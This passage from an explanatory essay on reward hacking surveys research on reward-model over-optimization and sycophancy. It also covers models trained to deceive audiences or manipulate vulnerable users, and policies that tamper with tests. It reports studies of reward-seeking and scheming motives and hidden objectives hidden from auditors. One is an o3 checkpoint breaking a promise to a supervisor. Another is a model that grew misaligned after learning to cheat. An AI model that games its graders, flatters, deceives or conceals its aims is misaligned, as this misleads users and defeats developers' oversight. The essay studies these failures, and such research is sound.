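The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at $d=2$, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. It would take about 24 million samples per prompt to lose the whole gain. Best-of-n over-optimizes slowly because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully at $n=60{,}000$.

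Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$, so even a small drop in $\beta$ can raise the peak considerably. With $\alpha$ at 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from about $d=10$ to $d=20$ and raises the best gold score from 3.1 to 5.0.

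Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. But both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was almost the same. If exploiting the reward model had depended on the policy's capability, the larger policy should have done more of it. However, the comparison covered only two sizes, and both policies were weak by current standards.

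A KL penalty didn't help either. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

More preference data helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N selection reached with each reward model for N up to 8,192. The peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that range of $M$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fit about as well, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns.

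Aouad and colleagues also derived a ceiling on the average gain in true quality:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, more optimization can't raise the ceiling, however well the developers use their data. They should therefore let $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N selection, where $K$ is about $\log N-1$, doubling the number of comparisons justifies roughly doubling the number of samples. The experiments used only selection and an idealized reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show how closely a trained policy would follow the rule.

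### Which faults grow

The gold score measures overall quality, so it doesn't tell developers which faults to expect. Shapira and colleagues worked out when a particular fault, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, becomes more common under the KL-penalized optimum. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the starting model's faulty answers and $m_0$ the average over its other answers. If these make up shares $p_1$ and $p_0$ of the total, the share of faulty answers changes by

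$$\frac{p_1p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over all answers. The fault grows if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. It hardly changes if the starting model almost never commits it, or almost always does.

Light optimization favors whichever group of answers scores higher on average, but under heavy optimization a few extreme scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 6. Corrections score far higher on average, and under lighter optimization ($\tau=2$) training makes agreement rarer. Under heavier optimization ($\tau=1$), the few agreeing answers that score 6 are enough to make agreement more common, which a developer who checked only the averages would not expect.

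Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who compare answers. They conjecture that it is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. They also derive $\tau\log(m_1/m_0)$ as the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing agreement. For a uniform flattery bonus of 0.2, the penalty is exactly 0.2. But to apply it, developers need a program that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and the policy could learn to exploit that program's errors too.

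In their experiments, a policy trained with PPO agreed with users' mistakes more often than its starting model did, but they tested the direction of the effect for individual prompts only with best-of-N selection. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same rule by training robot policies, and they made most of their predictions beforehand.

In one task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer scores each attempt from camera images. Before training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14%. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Rewarding the policy using the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by a statistically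 insignificant 1.6. Training against a second reward model caused the same problem. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, where policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of attempts, compared with 8% before training.

A developer could easily have missed this, because task success was rising and Robometer seemed accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failures made little progress, which made them easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

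Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer attempts, 0.64 to 0.61 on average, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. This refines a conclusion from the rent-seeking experiments described earlier, where a fault grew only if the reward model scored it higher. A faulty answer only has to outscore the answers it replaces, not the right one. A mediocre cereal can gain customers at the same time as the best one if both take them from brands that hardly anyone likes. Similarly, if an assistant's early answers to the business plan are mostly rambling, training may increase both good corrections and empty praise.

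The behavior a fault replaces depends on the task. In a second experiment, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The initial policy picked a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy directly replaced stacking the target. Training would therefore favor the decoy only if its stacks scored higher than the target's. Luo and colleagues predicted this for one of three arrangements, and there training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. Wrong stacks disappeared in the other two.

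The rule gave the right answer in all nine main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. Each check needed at most 512 attempts by the initial policy, while a single training run took 5,040. However, someone has to decide which fault to look for and label the attempts that show it. The check therefore won't reveal an error that nobody has thought of, and this limitation matters for chat assistants.

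### Competing for an audience

The food trials couldn't show competition selecting harmful products, because researchers chose the menus. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) created such a competition for language models. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

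For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to produce the message the majority chose and the reasoning that had led the model to write it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

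The setup closely matches the market comparison and does not reward deception itself. El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for faults in messages about new products, candidates and articles. Its verdicts agreed with human checks on 88 of 100 messages. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault.

| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
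| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
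| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Most of the faults became more common, but many of the changes are small. The paper's best-known figures are relative increases. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the Llama model trained on choices alone and the rise from the one trained on both choices and comments. That 14% is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. El and Zou ran the fault detector three times, and in two of the runs the rates before and after training were identical. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's social media posts, where the disinformation rate in every run was below 2% before training and above 4.6% after training on choices and comments.

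In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention the material. After training on choices, the pitch praised the case's "high-quality materials", and after training on comments too, it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions. In another example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

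Such details might win because they make a message more vivid, and the simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't have known that the silicone was invented. But the fact that sales and deception rose together doesn't prove that deception increased sales. Qwen misrepresented products about 50% more often after training on choices, yet it won only 50.1% of contests against its untrained version. On social media, Llama won more contests after training while its disinformation fell. Researchers could test the link more directly, using an approach drawn from the robot experiments, by sorting the untrained model's pitches into honest and misleading ones and checking whether the misleading ones already beat the typical pitch.

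Which faults grew depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. We would expect this if the policy resembles a market, because sellers adapt to their particular customers' weaknesses.

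Real people also preferred the product descriptions from Llama trained on choices and comments, picking them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56%), about the same share as the simulated audience. They weren't asked to judge honesty, and the test doesn't show whether the descriptions they preferred were the misleading ones.

This market lacked the defenses of real ones, such as returns, angry reviews and lawsuits. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalize made-up claims that simulated users can't detect. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data when they tried to train GPT-4o mini on it, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

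A policy may treat some users differently from others, as companies do with their customers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize those users and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for being too flattering.

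Averages conceal this kind of exploitation. Even if a model manipulated every vulnerable user, only one conversation in 50 would show it, and a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of missing it entirely. A policy can also target these users without wanting approval. If certain users' messages indicate that they will reward manipulation, selection can favor manipulation in response to those messages alone. The policy does need to detect the signs of vulnerability, unlike a bakery that pipes the same smell at every passerby.

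### Retraining the reward model

All the evaluators discussed so far stayed fixed while the policy trained, but in practice developers can collect new human judgments on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. The 2023 essay *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, from the research organization FAR.AI, doubted that this would be enough. It rated RLHF as carrying a high risk of exploitation because training rewards the policy partly for exploiting the reward model. Greater capability didn't seem to prevent exploitation. In one experiment, an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beat it 97% of the time.

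One hopeful reply is that RLHF can work even though the policy will find errors in the reward model. Exploits appear in the answers that people rate, people mark them down, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. Until the next batch of ratings arrives, the reward model only needs to be accurate about the answers the policy currently gives, not about every possible adversarial input. Each batch allows a little more optimization. This argument depends on people recognizing bad answers.

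The main disagreement is about how many ratings this takes. The process should be practical if one correction teaches the reward model to give low scores to a whole family of tricks, but if people must mark down nearly every trick separately, the policy may find new ones faster than people can rate them. A correction could also come too late, after the policy has learned a bad habit. One proposed remedy is to return the policy to an earlier version after each correction and train it again with the repaired reward model. This would remove any habits learned from the faulty scores, but training would take much longer.

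Gao and colleagues projected what repeated retraining could achieve. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\text{RL}}\log k)$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the gold score. Taken literally, the formula implies that ten rounds can achieve ten times the best gain of a single round. Gains can't keep growing this way forever, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so that each new reward model is as reliable about the changed policy as the first was about the original. The two sides disagree about this assumption, so the projection can't settle their disagreement.

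Some recent methods retrain the reward model without new human feedback. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use the policy's answers as hard training examples. They add a component to the reward model that predicts the average score for each prompt. Answers that score well above the prediction are treated as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and training widens the gap between the two groups' scores. The policy then trains on the updated scores, and the cycle repeats. The researchers describe this as a contest in which the policy exposes the reward model's weaknesses and the reward model is trained to correct them.

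Average accuracy on six tests of reward models rose modestly, from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 30.2%. But the labels come from the reward model's own scores. If it overrates an answer full of empty praise, the update treats that answer as a good example and raises its score. The method may sharpen distinctions that the reward model already gets mostly right, but I don't see how it could detect that the model overrates praise.

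*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so that it can follow changes in the policy during training. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, the resulting policies had win rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher than those from ordinary RLOO training. This method also labels its own examples, by treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one. The activations add information about the policy but no new judgment about which answer is better.

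The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as part of a hypothesis, that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots. Self-labeling is one way this could happen, since a policy that produces more overrated answers also gives the reward model more training in overrating them.

Retraining seems most promising when it uses information from outside the loop. Luo and colleagues used the simulator to repair Robometer. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, because the new images showed that drawer in its original position. In the stacking arrangement where the fault had grown, wrong stacks disappeared and task success rose from 19%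 to 82%. On the drawer task, the results closely matched those from training on the simulator's own record.

That repair ended one exploit, and no other obviously replaced it on those tasks. But the researchers knew what the error was and could undo its effects exactly. A developer can't reset a conversation to remove only the flattery. For chat assistants, the nearest equivalent is new human ratings, which I expect to fix the errors that raters notice and leave the policy free to exploit the rest.

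### Finding errors without looking for them

In several of these experiments, the policy can't be trying to exploit anything. In best-of-N selection, the policy never changes. Luo and colleagues also tested robots whose movement-generating network they had frozen. Training changed only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into the network. Wrong-object failures grew in 11 of 20 training runs, even though such a selector can't plan to fool Robometer.

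Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could. A capable policy might recognize an error from a description of the reward model and exploit it without first finding it by chance.

The language models in *Moloch's Bargain* are harder to interpret. Those trained on comments learned to predict what an audience would think of a message, so they had some representation of their evaluator. El and Zou found that training on comments and training on choices alone had similar effects on the faults, on average. The models may have used their predictions to decide what to write, or they may have picked up the style of messages that had won before. Either process would produce a pitch that mentions silicone. To tell which happened, researchers would need to change the models' beliefs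 about the audience, as in the test for reward-seeking described earlier.

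## Experiments on what the trained policy is aiming at

The invented silicone in the watch case pitch could come from a policy that worked out what its audience wanted to read, or from one that picked up a winning style. Both would write the same pitch and earn the same reward, so we can't tell them apart by their behavior in training. The same problem arises when training goes well, because a policy that aims for a high score then behaves just as its developers intend.

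In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) assume that training strengthens whatever computations lead to rewarded behavior, and they work out which motives training could therefore favor. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. The agent might want reward itself, or something close to it. It might instead be a schemer, which wants something unrelated in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns reward now because a high-scoring model is more likely to be released and gain influence. Or it might have several smaller motives that together lead to a high score, such as wanting to sound agreeable and wanting tests to pass, even faulty ones.

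A schemer can be hard to distinguish from a model that wants reward. If the flattering assistant learned that graders now penalize praise, either model would stop praising the business plan, as long as the schemer's release depended on its scores.

The motive that developers intend is at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed, because an agent that only wants correct code loses points on a faulty test. Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this rules out the intended motive. Training never optimizes a policy perfectly, and many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. The resulting motives also depend on the starting model and the variety of tasks. A patchwork of motives can earn the maximum reward if developers use only a few scoring methods, but it may include none that fits an unfamiliar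 task, where a general desire for reward would do better.

This account omits the process that Turner relies on most, in which an AI's own reflection might change its motives. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen regretted not having stressed the omission of such reflection, which could turn out to be the main cause of an AI's motives.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

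In the first version of their experiment, Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed one belief at a time. One copy of a model learned that some authority preferred list comprehensions, and another copy learned the reverse. They only later used the matched sets of documents described above, in which the grader and users disagree.

The researchers tried this on models they had already trained to please a known authority, and it failed. The models' behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer.

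The contrastive version prevents this by making the grader $G$ and a rival authority $D$ disagree about a coding feature $f$. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses the feature, and the subscripts show what it learned about each authority's preference, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that always follows the grader scores +100 percentage points, and one that always follows the rival scores −100. A model that writes comprehensions out of habit scores zero, however strong the habit. A model that gave equal weight to the grader and the rival would also score zero, so a zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the grader.

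The researchers convert the rates to log-odds when they average over different tasks, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 1% to 5% counts about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%.

Each authority's preference is described in about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents explain what the authority rewards but never show an AI model complying, because a model might simply imitate such examples. The preferences concern choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and recovering from errors or stopping at the first one. The authorities compared with the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which the researchers expected to matter least.

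Early on, models could answer direct questions about these preferences but often didn't apply them when writing code. The researchers changed the training recipe to make the beliefs more prominent, but recall stayed low on some tasks. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean that the model isn't aiming to satisfy its grader, or only that the documents had little effect.

### Testing models whose aims are known

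To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority (users, graders or OpenAI's leadership). For each copy, they told the original model to serve that authority in a workspace full of conflicting preferences and kept the runs in which it did. The original model then rewrote its reasoning as though pleasing the authority were its own goal, and the researchers trained the copy on the rewritten runs.

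On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three models. For example, when the grader and users disagreed, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions shifted 81 points toward the grader's preference. Results for the user-pleasing model were less clear. On three of the four sets of tasks, it leaned slightly toward the grader when the grader and users disagreed. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training hadn't fully overcome this, though it had moved the model toward users. The test therefore seems more reliable for measuring how a model has changed than for ranking the authorities it follows.

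Aims planted by a little fine-tuning may also be shallower than those that develop during a long training run. For a stronger check, the team used two models it hadn't made. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, on coding tasks that rewarded passing tests. Both models had learned to cheat by tampering with the tests. The table gives the shift toward the grader's preference for comprehensions, in percentage points.

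| Model | Grader against users | Average over the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat | 83 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat | 7 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have picked up a general tendency to satisfy graders as well as the tricks. Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Redwood independently had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply, which mildly supports the measure. However, the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi K2.5, as another company's model, may not treat those as authorities over it.

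The Kimi result may also be an example of cheating without much reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has merely learned to skip difficult tests. Conversely, a model can care a great deal about its grader and never cheat.

### How o3 changed during training

The team then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. The team fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint to test every combination of feature, pair of authorities and direction.

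On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to all three rivals. In tests between the rivals, the gaps in influence stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The flat gaps suggest that the model wasn't just becoming more deferential to authority in general. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. If the model had always cared more about graders than about anyone else, better absorption would have widened only the gaps that involved the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations separately, including the later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found none that adequately accounted for the increase.

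Because the choice of quotation marks is harmless, the researchers also tested honesty. One set of documents stated that graders reward finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set stated the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish its coding task without it.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. When graders rewarded honesty, OpenAI's leadership supposedly still wanted the task finished, so the late checkpoint usually kept its promise despite what it had learned about its developers' wishes.

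The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before training on any documents as it did after learning that graders reward finishing the task, so it may already have assumed that they do. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because both made honesty more prominent, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

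In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint notes that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that its score will depend on passing the tests, and decides to make the promise and break it. How often a model mentions graders is a poor measure of how much they influence its behavior. In a separate set of tests, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts, yet in the honesty test the late one was far more sensitive to graders' preferences. Both also took actions aimed at the grader more often than they mentioned the grader.

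The late checkpoint resembles evaluation-child, who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be good work. This counts against expecting training on rewards to produce mostly value-driven agents. It doesn't directly test Turner's prediction about models that choose reward over the task, because finishing the task in the promise test also earns the reward. Another selected transcript comes closer to testing that prediction. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data reveals a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint notices the conflict and answers 4.

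### Reward as an end or as a means

The contrastive test can't show whether the late checkpoint wanted its grader's approval for its own sake. One commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argued that a schemer would probably avoid such simple gaming because it is so plainly exposing, so a model that games this way probably wants reward in the current task. This seems right for a skilled schemer, but a less skilled one might not realize how the gaming would look to its developers.

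Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that could distinguish a model that wants reward from one that wants influence after its release. Developers credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency. One that wants influence should refuse, so that its aim stays hidden. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that a model can pursue without extra reasoning about what it is good for. Several similar goals share those advantages, so these two are not the only possibilities.

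The difference matters most when nobody is grading. A model that pleases graders only to get something else has no reason to keep pleasing them once they lose their power over it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by members of the same team, begins with the question of whether reward-seekers are harder to align. It considers the case that they are strongest for models that use approval as a means.

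More training against bad behavior might not fix either kind, since a reward-seeker could just learn what graders dislike in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that anti-scheming training generalized much less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

The results come from one training run of one model family, tested mostly on short programming tasks. The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. A more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

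### Exploiting errors known only from a description

A policy that acts on beliefs about its evaluator can exploit an error without first stumbling on it. Samuel Marks and colleagues demonstrated this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had only read about. Anthropic later repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using documents describing 52 biases.

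This weakens the protection sampling provides against rare errors. A policy that had read about an error and wanted a high score could exploit it at the first opportunity, even if it had never come up in training. The market comparison would then have to include companies that can read a report on consumers' weaknesses before they design a product.

Marks and colleagues produced this tendency on purpose, so their experiment shows that it can generalize, not how often ordinary training creates it. They built the model to test whether auditors could find its hidden objective. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* recounts that four teams of people investigated it. Testers who can only question the replicated model from outside fail to find the objective, so this is another case in which behavior alone doesn't reveal what a policy is aiming at.

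### What happens when a policy learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks with exploitable tests went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Other researchers have partly reproduced this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

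Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this result in *Shallow Beliefs*, using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to get around the tests. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for a violation. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, its behavior in unrelated situations did not get worse.

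The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that hadn't. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was also the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. Another replication found no measurable benefit, so its success may depend on the model or the setup.

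In both versions, the same tests rewarded the same kind of cheating. The versions differed only in whether cheating broke the rules, and this changed how the model behaved elsewhere. The market comparison can explain why the cheating grew, but not why it spread to other situations in only one version. Turner's view of reward fits better, since he expects training to strengthen the computations that led to a rewarded action. Those computations may differ depending on whether the model represents its cheating as misbehavior or as doing what it was asked.

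Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described cheating favorably, defended this view when challenged, and rated its own cheating more highly. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, while the other model's scored 0.25 to 0.36. In another experiment, models trained on documents that linked cheating to specific ethical views did adopt those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can form new associations but don't easily override old ones, such as the link between cheating and being bad.

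This is a reason to be cautious about the contrastive test, which plants beliefs in the same way. Shallow beliefs would mainly make reward-seeking harder to detect, and they can't easily explain the late o3 checkpoint's 78-point gap in promise-breaking. Side effects are also a concern because Jose and Stastny's documents increased one kind of misconduct before the model had learned to cheat, though any side effects that both copies share should cancel out when the researchers compare the copies.

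### Rewarding a policy for breaking its own rules

If learning to cheat can change a policy's character, instilling a character beforehand might prevent the cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the contrastive study. They trained it to follow a written constitution with rules about honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The constitution also included a liking for certain cheeses, which made it easy to check how much of the constitution the model had absorbed. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

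On coding tasks that models could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% during training. Character-trained models learned to cheat too, reaching 52% with one version of the constitution and 13% with another, but repeated training runs varied so much that this difference may mean little. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution during this training didn't reduce the cheating.

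In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests reworded in a particular style. After 60 training steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by 120 steps the gap had nearly closed. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm delayed the change about as much, so the rule itself didn't cause the delay.

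By the end, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came with reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model gave this kind of reasoning in 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. The character-trained models retained their rules but interpreted them to allow the rewarded answer, much as people did in the experiments on motivated reasoning. The comparison to a person fits these models well, but it offers little reassurance about them.

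Turner's argument does not imply that values will withstand such training. A value-driven agent can avoid a line of thought it expects to be misleading, but these models could not control which of their answers training reinforced.

More of the character survived outside the behavior that earned reward. On short written tasks unlike the coding problems, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. After the training on harmful requests, lying increased in the original model but barely in the character-trained ones. The taste in cheese mostly lasted. In earlier studies, intended traits also survived later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that those traits may have lasted because the reinforcement learning didn't reward the opposite behavior.

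Cheating also doesn't always spread as it did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. Severe misconduct in unrelated conversations stayed near zero in all of these models, although the models took harmful actions somewhat more often when acting as agents.

In another experiment, the researchers took the original gpt-oss-20b, which had no character training, and rewarded harmful answers only if the user had first claimed to be one of the model's graders and to mark down cautious replies. Before this training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the claim. Partway through, it gave harmful answers to up to a third of the requests without the claim. After 150 steps, it did so for under 1% of those requests and for 96% of the requests with the claim.

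Before 94% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning included the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply, and before 22% it included a remark that the conversation might be a test. A paraphrase that avoided the original wording also worked, and versions in which the user denied being a grader worked less well, so the model was responding at least partly to the meaning of the claim.

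This resembles reward-seeking, and it developed through selection in a model that had shown no sign of it on these requests. But training would have reinforced responding to any cue that reliably marked the rewarded requests. If those requests had all mentioned the weather instead, the model would presumably have learned to respond to that. The contrastive test could show whether the model now responds to graders in general. The result also comes from a single training run.

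### Scoring well without thinking about reward

Some policies earn high reward with no apparent notion of a grader. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its behavior tracked neither reward nor coins, much as Turner's robot might learn to touch red things when the goal is always red.

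Some capable language models also adjust their behavior little to suit their graders. Kimi K2.5 could already write working code before Redwood trained it to cheat, yet its use of comprehensions shifted by an average of only 2 points toward the grader's preference. The early o3 checkpoint's honesty depended only modestly on its beliefs about the grader. The models that Højmark and colleagues tested sought reward to varying degrees, and further training could increase their reward-seeking.

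A policy also can't learn from opportunities that it never takes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to get models to cheat by training them on coding tasks with exploitable flaws, mostly using versions of Qwen 3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. Jose and Stastny also gave their model hints, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had done. A policy's existing inclinations therefore limit what reward can teach it, which fits the comparison to a person. Højmark and colleagues expect this limit to weaken as models become more aware of how developers train and test them, because they can then work out what a grader rewards without much trial and error.

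## What has been seen in released and frontier models

Experimenters can give two copies of a model opposite beliefs and compare them. Evidence from released models is harder to interpret, because several things usually change at once and the developer decides what to publish. But the rewards in these cases come from real training runs, and some of the faults reached millions of people.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

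On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous."

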